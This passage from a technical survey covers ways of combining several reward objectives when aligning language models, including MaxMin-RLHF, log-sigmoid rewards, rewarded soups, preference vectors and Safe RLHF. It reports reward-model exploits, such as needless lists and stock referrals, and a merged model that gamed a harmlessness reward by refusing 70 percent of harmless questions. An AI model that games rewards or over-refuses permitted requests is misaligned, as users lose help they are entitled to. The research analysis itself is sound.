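The minimum can also be taken over groups of people with different preferences. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices averages them. Suppose that 80 percent of labelers prefer response A to response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20 percent prefer A one time in ten. Across all labelers, A is preferred 74 percent of the time, so the reward model scores A about 1.05 above B, although a model fitted to the minority would score A 2.2 below B. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on a group's loss from such training. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with controlled preference data.

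Their remedy has three steps:

1. Start with one reward model per group. Assign each labeler to the model that best predicts that labeler's choices, retrain each model on its own labelers' pairs, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. Estimate the current policy's average reward for every group and find the lowest.
3. Update the policy with PPO on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, then return to step 2.

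In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the preference data favored positive movie reviews and 20 percent favored short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences. They did this for three pairs of groups. Each cell in the table gives the win rates over the original model for both groups in a pair, as judged by GPT-4. The ratios show how many users from each group supplied the data for a single reward model.

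| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF's large gains are over the baseline trained on 10:1 data, but its own reward models seem to have been trained on data from evenly divided users. Its gains over the 1:1 baseline range from 1 to 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt counts once.

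Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF is weakest for small minorities. They repeated the movie-review test with different minority shares, and the minority's results came close to the majority's only when it supplied about 20 percent of the data. With less data, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so the policy was optimized for a poor estimate of what the group wanted. SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of shared features from everyone's choices and uses each group's choices only to learn that group's weights on those features. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

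### The minimum while the model writes

A developer can also apply the minimum without retraining the policy. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model generates 16 continuations of 16 tokens each. A separate value model for each objective predicts the final reward from each continuation. The algorithm then finds the worst-case weights for the objectives, keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value, and repeats this for the next 16 tokens.

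They tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. GPT-4o judged both qualities, and a response won only if its worse result beat that of the original model. The win rate was 59.1 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for equal weights and 54.6 percent for a policy trained with GRPO on an equally weighted reward. With about 1,000 prompts, the 1.5-point lead over equal weights could be due to chance. In a separate test with up to ten objectives, the worst reward fell as objectives were added but stayed higher than with equal weights.

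### The price of the minimum

Scoring by the minimum can reject a much better response over a trivial difference. Suppose response P scores 1.0 for both helpfulness and safety, and response T scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. P's minimum is higher, so training favors P, losing 2.0 points of helpfulness to gain 0.1 of safety.

Scoring by the worst objective also lets whichever reward model scores lowest determine the result. Suppose that P scores 1.0 for both helpfulness and safety, while a refusal scores −0.5 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. P wins, with a minimum of 1.0 against −0.5. Subtracting 2 from every safety score, which Bradley-Terry training permits, changes the scores to (1.0, −1.0) for P and (−0.5, −0.5) for the refusal. The refusal now wins, although the safety model still ranks all responses as before. The same shift would not change the choice under a weighted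 sum.

Random errors have a similar effect. If the safety score has an error with a standard deviation of 1, errors that push P's safety score below its helpfulness score lower the minimum, but errors that push it above have no effect. P's average reward therefore drops from 1.0 to 0.60. A response with true scores of 0.7 for helpfulness and 3.0 for safety still averages 0.70, so it now beats P. A noisy safety model can therefore train the policy to give less helpful answers in exchange for an unnecessary safety margin.

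Some rules fall between the average and the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a family of rules governed by an exponent p, with max-min training at p = −∞. For two positive scores, the power mean ((r₁^p + r₂^p)/2)^(1/p) illustrates the idea. It equals the ordinary average at p = 1. As p decreases from 1, T scores higher than P until p falls below about −6.6.

### Adding log-sigmoid rewards

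Another compromise starts from the probability that a response is good enough on every objective. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good on an objective if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is σ(rᵢ − cᵢ), where cᵢ is the reference response's score. If the judgments on different objectives are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm gives the reward:

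u(x, y) = log σ(r₁(x, y) − c₁(x)) + … + log σ(r_K(x, y) − c_K(x))

The ideal policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by p^(1/β), where p is the probability that the response is good on every objective. The table sets both references at zero and adds a response U that is extremely helpful but unsafe.

| Response | Scores | Average | Minimum | Log-sigmoid sum | Probability good on both |
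|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −0.63 | 53% |
| Q | 1.3, −1.0 | 0.15 | −1.0 | −1.55 | 21% |
| T | 3.0, 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.9 | −0.39 | 68% |
| U | 6.0, −1.0 | 2.50 | −1.0 | −1.32 | 27% |

The log-sigmoid sum is highest for T, which avoids the absurd result of using the minimum, and it still ranks P far above U. The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, so extra helpfulness soon adds little to the sum. Perfect helpfulness would raise Q's sum by only 0.24. When a safety score is well below its reference, each further point lost lowers the sum by nearly one point. A response needs a safety score above about 0.14 to beat P, however helpful it is.

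The 53 percent figure assumes independence. If the labelers who found P safe were the same ones who found it helpful, its probability of being good on both would be 73 percent. In that extreme case, the joint probability equals the lower of the two separate ones, so the rule again takes the minimum.

References replace weights as the way to balance objectives. Lowering an objective's reference makes its reward level off sooner, so more of the optimization goes toward the others. References must also vary by prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero across prompts. In tests on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues found that a fixed reference of zero did worse than the untransformed reward for this reason. They estimated each prompt's reference from 64 sampled responses or, for harmlessness, used a stock refusal as the reference.

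### Training in order of priority

A lexicographic order compares responses on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. The objectives need no common scale, because the order never weighs a point of safety against a point of helpfulness. But continuous scores almost never tie, so the first objective decides nearly every comparison. With safety first, a useless answer with a safety score of 1.01 would beat a helpful one with a slightly lower safety score. Practical methods therefore have to define when an objective is good enough, with a fixed limit or some other test.

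*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026), a paper from Cohere and Mila, introduces LMOPD, a method that chooses among teacher models instead of combining rewards. LMOPD first trains specialist teachers on separate rewards. A student model then writes eight responses to each prompt, and one teacher corrects each response by supplying its probabilities for the next token at each position.

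LMOPD checks the objectives in order of priority and chooses the teacher for the first one on which the response is deficient. A response is deficient on a pass-or-fail objective, such as correctness, if it fails, and on a continuous objective, such as conciseness, if it scores below the average for its group of eight. A wrong answer therefore goes to the accuracy teacher even if it is also too long, and even if all eight answers are wrong, when the correctness reward would give GRPO no training signal. If a response has no deficiency, the student serves as its own teacher and hardly changes.

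The teacher for a lower objective may still push against a higher one. At each token, LMOPD represents a teacher's correction as the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities, shifted so that its average under the student is zero. If the correction d points against a higher-priority teacher's correction h, meaning that d · h is negative, LMOPD replaces it with

d − (d · h / ‖h‖²) · h

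Suppose the student gives equal probability to finishing, checking the result and starting over. The conciseness teacher's correction is (2, −1, −1), which favors finishing, and the accuracy teacher's correction, h, is (−1, 1, 0), which favors checking. Their dot product is −3 and ‖h‖² is 2, so the new conciseness correction is (0.5, 0.5, −1). It still discourages starting over but no longer favors finishing over checking. Accuracy may still fall, because the test treats rare and common tokens alike and is applied to one token at a time.

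Jang and colleagues tested LMOPD on competition math with a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. They ranked accuracy first, then reasoning quality, then conciseness, and used one teacher for the first two. The table shows the percentage of each specialist's improvement over the starting model that a policy kept. Correctness-gated training gives no reward to wrong answers, and the rewarded soup gives the reasoning specialist twice the weight of the conciseness specialist.

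| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | −457.9 | −154.4 | 355.8 |
| GDPO, 25 times the weight on accuracy | −31.5 | −2.4 | 90.5 |
| Correctness-gated training | 70.0 | 40.2 | 49.1 |
| Rewarded soup | 72.7 | 84.3 | 44.4 |
| LMOPD | 102.9 | 103.3 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 100 | 100 | 39.2 |

LMOPD kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning and 46.9 percent of the gain in conciseness. However, the reasoning specialist alone already had 39.2 percent of the conciseness gain, so LMOPD added less than 8 points. The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of 15.5 points, because the specialist had improved accuracy by only 3.3 points. Two further training runs kept 89 and 120 percent of the accuracy gain.

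With four specialists and five objectives, LMOPD kept 90.6 percent of the gain in accuracy and 88.6 percent of the gain in correct reasoning. No other combined model kept more than 57.1 percent of the first or 63.5 percent of the second. LMOPD also kept 28.0 percent of the gain in conciseness, but it scored slightly below the starting model on verification and efficiency. The specialist in correct reasoning alone kept 100 percent of the gain on both top objectives, so it was at least as good as LMOPD by the stated priorities.

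Strict priority leaves few responses for the later objectives. If 70 percent of responses pass the first check and half pass each later one, 17.5 percent go to the teacher for a third objective but only about 4 percent go to the teacher for a fifth. The projection step hardly ever applied with two specialists. With four, it raised the retained accuracy gain from 54.0 to 90.6 percent, though each figure comes from one training run.

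Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, apply priorities to gradients when training a model to explain product descriptions. They build perpendicular directions from the objectives' gradients, starting with basic capabilities, and split the summed gradient into components along those directions. As their equations stand, the components add up to the same summed gradient, so any protection must come from the next step, which clips each component to a range set by prompts that explicitly ask for completeness, accuracy and coverage.

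### Tests for overoptimization

Of these rules, only the log-sigmoid sum has been tested directly for overoptimization. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty, using 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used a larger reward model to measure the share of responses that beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. With the best weighted sum, this share fell at high KL divergence. The log-sigmoid sum did better at every divergence, with the largest advantage where the weighted sum overoptimized. It also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 samples. When they trained on one objective at a time, the log-sigmoid transformation reduced two known exploits: needless lists and stock advice to see a professional.

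The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors. The advantage also held for helpfulness and harmlessness separately when PaLM 2, a more independent judge, was used, but Wang and colleagues did not report PaLM 2 results for the combined reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not vary the strength of optimization. Son and colleagues varied it, but used GPT-4o at only one setting. Jang and colleagues evaluated LMOPD after a fixed 40 or 80 steps, and the judge that scored its reasoning had also supplied the training scores. LMOPD's accuracy results are more reliable evidence, because they come from comparing final answers with known solutions.

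## Averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards

A weighted sum, a minimum or a priority order fixes the balance between objectives before training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. The developer can instead choose the balance after training, by training a separate model on each reward and averaging the models' weights (their parameters, not the weights on the objectives).

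*Rewarded soups* gives the procedure:

1. Start from one pretrained model that already follows instructions.
2. Make a copy for each reward, and train each copy on its own reward alone. This produces one expert per reward, with parameters θ₁, …, θ_N.
3. Average the experts parameter by parameter to get λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where the coefficients λ are at least zero and sum to 1. The resulting model is a rewarded soup.
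4. Try many sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the one that gives the best balance.

A soup is the same size as one expert, so it takes no more compute to run. Soups can also need fewer training runs, because step 4 uses only generated responses and their scores. With two rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, covering every balance takes 11 training runs with weighted sums and 2 with soups. With three rewards it takes 66 and 3, and with five it takes 1,001 and 5. This saving disappears if the developer already knows the right weights, because a weighted sum then needs only one run, while a soup still needs one per reward.

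### Why the average of two networks can work

The output of a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks could be useless. *Rewarded soups* therefore states two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity. If R_k(θ) is the average of reward k for the policy with parameters θ, then for every reward and every set of coefficients

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

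For example, if two experts average 2 and −3 on safety, an equal soup must average at least −0.5. The second hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that the soups together cover the whole Pareto front. If it holds, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some soup is the best available policy. This is a much stronger claim because it compares soups with every policy the same training procedure could produce, while the first hypothesis compares them only with the experts.

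Both hypotheses depend on a shared starting point. Consider a tiny network with two hidden units:

f(x) = b₁ · max(0, a₁x) + b₂ · max(0, a₂x)

With a = (1, −1) and b = (1, −1), the network returns x for every input. Swapping its two units gives a = (−1, 1) and b = (−1, 1), and the network still returns x. Averaging the two sets of parameters gives all zeros, so the averaged network always returns 0. Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in this way even if they behave identically. Copies of one pretrained model usually stay close enough together for each unit to keep its role. When *Rewarded soups* doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions, averaging still worked.

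Averaging can fail even when the models start from the same parameters. *LEMUR* (2026) trained two policies for a simulated running robot from the same starting parameters, using teachers with similar priorities. One teacher weighted two qualities 0.6 and 0.4, and the other weighted them 0.4 and 0.6. The averaged policies were still inadequate compromises. Since the teachers hardly disagreed, a more likely cause is that training moved the policies too far apart. *Rewarded soups* got good results from averaging on a simulated walking task, so averaging does not fail on all control problems.

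### What the coefficients mean

A model with a single parameter θ shows how a soup relates to a weighted sum. Let the rewards be −θ² and −(θ − 1)². The experts are at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and each scores 0 on its own reward and −1 on the other. The experts' scores average −0.5 on each reward, while the soup at the midpoint scores −0.25 on each. Linear mode connectivity holds, and this soup is also the best policy for an equally weighted sum of the rewards.

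Now change the first reward to −4θ². The experts stay where they were, but the equal soup is no longer a good choice.

| Policy | θ | −4θ² | −(θ − 1)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Best policy for equal weights | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.64 | −0.80 |
| Equal soup | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Second expert | 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The equal soup has a lower total than the first expert alone, and the total is highest with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. *Rewarded soups* shows that, for rewards of this shape, the best coefficient for each expert is proportional to the weight on its reward multiplied by the reward's curvature, here 4 and 1. By the same rule, the equal soup would suit someone who weights the second reward four times as heavily as the first, so coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 do not mean that a soup gives both objectives equal importance. Developers do not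 know the curvatures of real rewards, so they have to measure how each soup performs.

With two parameters, a and b, there may be no good coefficients. Suppose the rewards are −4a² − b² and −(a − 1)² − 4(b − 1)², with experts at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The equal soup at (0.5, 0.5) scores −1.25 on each reward, but the policy at (0.2, 0.8) scores −0.8 on each. No soup can reach that policy, because a soup applies the same coefficients to every parameter. Soups can therefore fail to be Pareto-optimal even when linear mode connectivity holds.

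*Rewarded soups* proves a bound on this loss for rewards that are quadratic in each parameter separately. Suppose each reward falls by Δ from its own expert to the other one, and M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any parameter. For equal weights, the bound simplifies to

shortfall ≤ Δ (M − 1)² / (4 (M + 1)²)

In the example, Δ is 5 and M is 4, so the bound is 0.45, which is exactly the gap between −0.8 and −1.25. When the curvatures are equal, the bound is zero and the best soup is optimal.

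The coefficients do act like objective weights in one special case. Suppose each expert is the ideal policy for its reward under the same KL penalty, so that

log π_i = log π₀ + r_i/β − a constant for each prompt

If the experts are similar, averaging their parameters roughly averages their outputs, and therefore their log probabilities, up to a constant. An equal soup of two experts is then close to the ideal policy for (r₁ + r₂)/2. The match is looser for text, because the network normalizes its probabilities at every token. This approximation may explain why, in one image-captioning test, *Rewarded soups* got nearly the best results by setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights.

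The same approximation limits how well a soup can protect against reward errors, because any error in r₁ or r₂ affects the soup just as it would affect a policy trained on the weighted sum.

*PoEM* (2026) tested how well existing single-reward experts predict the policy that training on combined rewards would produce. In a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness and brevity of reasoning, the predicted policy recovered the trained policy's entire reward gain at the three largest weights on the brevity reward. At the two largest, its reasoning was shorter than the trained policy's.

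### The LLaMA experiments

*Rewarded soups* tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, using PPO and LoRA adapters. The experts for each task shared all the original weights and differed only in the small matrices that LoRA adds. The tasks were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing movie reviews and replying as an assistant. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The reward models for the other tasks all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so they probably conflicted less.

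In every task, the soups scored above the straight line between the two experts. On the summarization tasks, *Rewarded soups* also trained a series of policies on weighted sums and compared the two fronts by hypervolume, measured here as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Soups were about 8 percent worse on news (0.367 against 0.340 for weighted sums) and 1 percent better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), a difference that could easily be noise. That is a good result for two training runs, although the summaries were only 16 to 32 tokens long.

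The policies were scored with the same reward models used to train them. The comparison therefore shows that soups score about as well as weighted-sum policies on the training rewards, but it cannot detect overoptimization of those rewards.

One published sample suggests that an expert can lose quality in ways its own reward does not measure. The source article was about vigilante mobs in Malawi killing people suspected of being vampires. The completeness expert reported the killings and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the US embassy. The accuracy expert wrote only: "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." That summary is hard to fault but gives little information, much like the news summaries that lost their numbers in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. With a coefficient of 0.8 on the accuracy expert, the soup of the two experts omitted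 the no-go zones and described the mobs as arresting suspected vampires instead of killing them. A single sample proves little, but mixing in an expert brings in its faults as well as its strengths.

### When the rewards conflict

Soups do worse as the rewards become less alike. In the captioning experiments, soups outperformed weighted sums for two similar measures of word overlap with human captions. Weighted sums did better when *Rewarded soups* paired a different overlap measure with METEOR, whose expert did worse on all the other metrics. They also did better in image generation when the rewards were two measures of beauty and a detector of unsafe images. The detector conflicted with the other two because it flagged low-quality images less often.

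Averaging experts trained on opposing rewards can cancel out their training. If one expert adds a change d to the starting parameters and the other subtracts it, their equal average is the starting model. Something similar may have happened in a test on locating objects in images. The average of experts for small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model's performance across all sizes, though training on a weighted sum of the rewards did no better.

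*Rewarded soups* proposes training one policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, then fine-tuning the specialists from it so that they start closer to a compromise. In captioning, adding a policy trained on a weighted sum to the average improved the Pareto front. A developer who has the compute for a few more runs can therefore train policies at several reward weightings and use averaging only for the trade-offs between them.

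Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested this approach in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* Their work builds on rewarded soups and on Personalized Soups, a 2024 method from Joel Jang and colleagues that also merges models trained on different rewards. They used MODPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies, giving helpfulness a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and harmlessness the rest. For a target weight such as 0.3, they averaged the adapters of the policies at 0.2 and 0.4, then compared the result with a policy trained directly at 0.3. They also tried using the policy with the nearest weight. The table gives the average difference from direct training.

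| Method | Helpfulness gap | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the two neighbors | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Nearest trained policy | 1.06 | 2.32 |

Averaging was clearly better on harm but no better on helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez detected no difference between averaging and direct training in half of their ten comparisons. The averaged policy for a weight of 0.9 was much less helpful than the directly trained one, even though it was made from the policies for 0.8 and 1. Those two policies were much more similar than two policies trained on separate single rewards would be, so an ordinary soup is a harder test of averaging. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each policy only once, and they recommend direct training wherever the exact behavior matters.

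Averaging adapters matrix by matrix, as Tsoi and Dönmez did, can also lose a change that the adapters share. An adapter changes the model's weights by the product BA of two matrices. If B and A are single numbers, an adapter with B = A = 1 and one with B = A = −1 both change the weight by 1, but averaging the factors gives B = A = 0 and therefore no change. Starting all the adapters from the same values makes this less likely, and averaging the products avoids it.

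One policy is enough for objectives that improve together, so it is worth checking for conflict before building a soup. Tsoi and Dönmez counted how often the preferred response in a pair differed between two objectives. In data labeled by people, it differed between helpfulness and correctness in 3 percent of pairs, and MODPO improved both objectives at every weight. It differed between helpfulness and brevity in 77 percent, and improving one usually made the other worse. The count was less useful for data labeled by GPT-4, where it suggested little conflict even though every policy scored lower than the reference policy on the second objective. The policies' responses had become long and repetitive, and both scores rose when the researchers blocked repetition during generation.

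In the competition-math tests of LMOPD, which used a larger model, a soup also kept less of the specialists' gains than LMOPD did.

### Whether averaging reduces overoptimization

Neither *Rewarded soups* nor Tsoi and Dönmez used a gold reward model to track how soups change as optimization gets stronger. A theoretical reason to expect some benefit is that averaging can pull a policy back toward the reference policy. Under the log-probability approximation, mixing an expert that has coefficient η with the reference policy has the same effect as training with a KL coefficient of β/η.

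In the earlier example with three responses, mixing the policy for β = 0.02 with the reference policy at η = 0.2 would give the policy for β = 0.1, raising mean acceptability from 0.47 to 0.82. Training with the heavier KL penalty from the start would achieve the same result. If two experts have both learned to write overlong answers, averaging them with each other would not help, because the averaged model keeps the exploit they share.

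Experiments with several models trained on the same reward isolate the effect of averaging from the trade-off between objectives. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged reward models in this way. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, averaged policies based on Gemma 7B, a Google model, in three stages:

1. Train two policies on the same reward, showing each the prompts in a different order. The KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the policy's own past parameters, so the limit loosens as training proceeds.
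2. Merge the two policies by spherical interpolation, which averages the changes made in training while preserving their size.
3. Move the merged policy most of the way back toward the starting model, usually keeping 30 percent of the change, and repeat from the first stage.

The kind of average used in the second stage affects how far the merged policy moves from the starting model. Ramé and colleagues found that the two policies' changes were almost perpendicular. An ordinary average of two perpendicular changes of length 1 has length 0.71, so the merged policy is closer to the starting model than either original policy. Spherical interpolation multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5, which keeps the length at 1. In their tests, it gave higher rewards than ordinary averaging, with a slightly higher KL divergence.

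Moving back toward the starting model gave a higher reward at the same KL divergence than stopping either training run early. Averaging therefore worked better here than the approximation predicts, at least as measured by the training reward. Merging up to five policies helped further. But Ramé and colleagues used their largest available reward model for training, so they had no stronger one to serve as a gold model. They acknowledge that the training reward model was accurate only near the starting policy.

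Side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, provide some outside evidence. On a scale where a slightly better answer earns 0.5, a single policy trained with the moving KL penalty averaged 0.07, while the merged policies averaged 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17 over five rounds. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence improved in every round, but these scores stopped rising after the third. That could be an early sign of overoptimization, or the policy may have had little left to learn from this reward. The merged policy from the third round also solved 66.8 percent of problems on a grade-school math benchmark, compared with 55.6 percent for Google's own release of the model, so the procedure had not damaged its general abilities.

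### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, extended the idea by also training models to do the opposite of what people want. They started from one instruction-tuned model and used DPO to train one copy on helpfulness preferences and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first gives a preference vector for helpfulness. They made a vector for harmlessness in the same way, then computed

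θ = θ_start + η_h · (helpfulness vector) + η_s · (harmlessness vector)

A developer can change either coefficient without retraining, and adding a new objective requires only one more pair of copies. The default coefficients of 1 move the model much further than a soup does. If the two copies for an objective changed by d and −d, the preference vector would be 2d, while an equal soup of two experts adds d/2 for each. In practice, the cosine similarity between the two changes was between −0.47 and −0.71, so they were not exact opposites.

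Liang and colleagues compared this method with a rewarded soup on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Reward and cost models from the same dataset produced the first two scores, and higher is better for both. The last column gives the share of harmless factual questions that the model refused to answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
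|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup, trained with PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 19% |
| Preference vectors, trained with DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
| Preference vectors, trained with PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that a merged model can be overoptimized. That model had the highest learned scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, yet it refused 70 percent of questions it should have answered. Liang and colleagues suspect that PPO exploited the harmlessness reward by making the model too cautious. Merging did not correct this, and the large merging coefficients may have made it worse.

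The comparison also shows that the training algorithm mattered at least as much as the merging method, since the soup used PPO and the main version of preference vectors used DPO. In a human evaluation, preference vectors had a win rate of 77.5 percent for helpfulness, compared with 38.4 percent for the soup, but the soup had a higher win rate for harmlessness, 58.6 percent to 52.2 percent. PPO also made the vectors less reproducible. Helpfulness vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with PPO and 0.999 with DPO, so a coefficient that works for one PPO run may not work for the next.

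Like soups, preference vectors don't guarantee a minimum score on any objective. When Liang and colleagues added a vector for supportive counseling to a 3-billion-parameter model that already had the other two, its honesty score fell from −1.17 to −1.86, below the starting model's −1.58. Adding a fourth vector, for honesty, raised that score to −0.07, but harmlessness fell from 3.59 with two vectors to 2.67 with four. A developer can test every candidate and reject those that score below a chosen limit, but only on the objectives someone has thought to measure. If no combination of the experts meets the limit and is still useful, the developer has to go back to training.

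## Maximizing helpfulness under a limit on harm

A developer may not know how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth, but may still be able to say how much harm is acceptable. The developer can then train for the most helpful policy within that limit. At Peking University, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea from earlier research on safe reinforcement learning to language models. Their procedure has four steps:

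1. Collect separate labels for helpfulness and harm.
2. Train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harm labels.
3. Set a limit on the policy's average cost.
4. Alternate between updating the policy and updating the weight on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, the most detailed answer is both the most helpful and the most harmful. A labeler who must pick the better answer has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and labelers will weigh them differently.

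Dai and colleagues therefore collected the judgments separately. A labeler first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The labeler then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes the same process for a larger dataset. Ji, Liu and colleagues required every safe response to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness, so that the rankings could not contradict the safety labels.

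Labelers agreed with one another on 69.00 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53 percent of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 61.65 percent when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90 percent of the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, but fewer than 80 percent of the overall preference labels.

The gain in agreement may not carry over to other data. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, agreement was only 62.39 percent for helpfulness and 60.91 percent for harmlessness, about the same as for the combined preferences of Dai and colleagues. Agreement on whether a response was safe was much higher, at 81.68 percent, which helps because the method depends on this label to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

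### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves its zero point arbitrary. A limit on harm needs a fixed zero, so the loss for the cost model c has two extra terms for each pair:

−log σ(c(worse) − c(better)) − log σ(s₁ · c(worse)) − log σ(s₂ · c(better))

Here "worse" is the more harmful response, and s₁ and s₂ are the two responses' safety labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The first term trains the model to rank responses by harm. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which amounts to comparing each response with an imaginary one whose cost is zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful.

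Suppose the worse response is harmful, the better one is safe, and the model gives them costs of 2 and −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 4 to both costs would leave the first term unchanged, but it would raise the safe response's cost to 3, its term to 3.05 and the total to 3.10. The safety labels therefore determine the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves free.

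Both the rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels mattered. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less. Training a classifier does little to make it distinguish mildly harmful responses from very harmful ones, so the policy gets a weaker signal for how to improve. With rankings alone, the cost model would have no boundary between safe and unsafe responses, and the developer would again have to choose a fixed weight.

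The cost model classified 95.6 percent of test responses correctly in the first round of training and about 85 percent in the two later rounds, whose prompts included deliberate attacks on the model. It ranked about 75 percent of pairs correctly in all three rounds.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier

Ideally, the limit would apply to every response. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. Leaving out the KL penalty for the moment, the problem is to

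maximize E[r(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ limit

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty whose weight λ can change:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − limit), with λ ≥ 0

The policy update tries to increase this quantity, and the multiplier update tries to decrease it. If the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so decreasing the total means raising λ. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls. The simplest update is

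new λ = λ + step · (average cost − limit), but never below 0

Suppose the limit is 0, the multiplier starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5. A batch of responses with an average cost of +2 raises the multiplier to 2. If the policy improves and the next batch averages +1, the multiplier still rises, to 2.5, because the cost is still above the limit. If the third batch averages −1, the multiplier falls back to 2 and helpfulness regains some influence.

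The rule in the appendix of the Safe RLHF paper works on the logarithm of the multiplier:

new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

This is also a gradient step, but taken on ln λ, which keeps λ positive without a separate check. The extra factor of λ makes a large difference to the size of the steps, as the same three batches show:

| Average cost of batch | Simple rule, step 0.5 | Logarithmic rule, α = 0.5 | Logarithmic rule, α = 0.01 |
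|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| +2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.020 |
| +1 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 1.031 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.020 |

Dai and colleagues used α = 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards, and smoothed the cost with a moving average. For small steps, λ changes by roughly α · λ² times the violation. A multiplier of 10 therefore changes 100 times as fast as a multiplier of 1. One that has fallen to 0.1 changes a hundredth as fast, so it will respond slowly if harm returns.

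Between these updates, PPO trains the policy on the combined reward (r − λc)/(1 + λ). With λ = 2.5, for example, helpfulness gets 29 percent of the weight and cost gets 71 percent. Dividing by 1 + λ prevents the policy's updates from growing with the multiplier.

### What the constraint adds to a weighted sum

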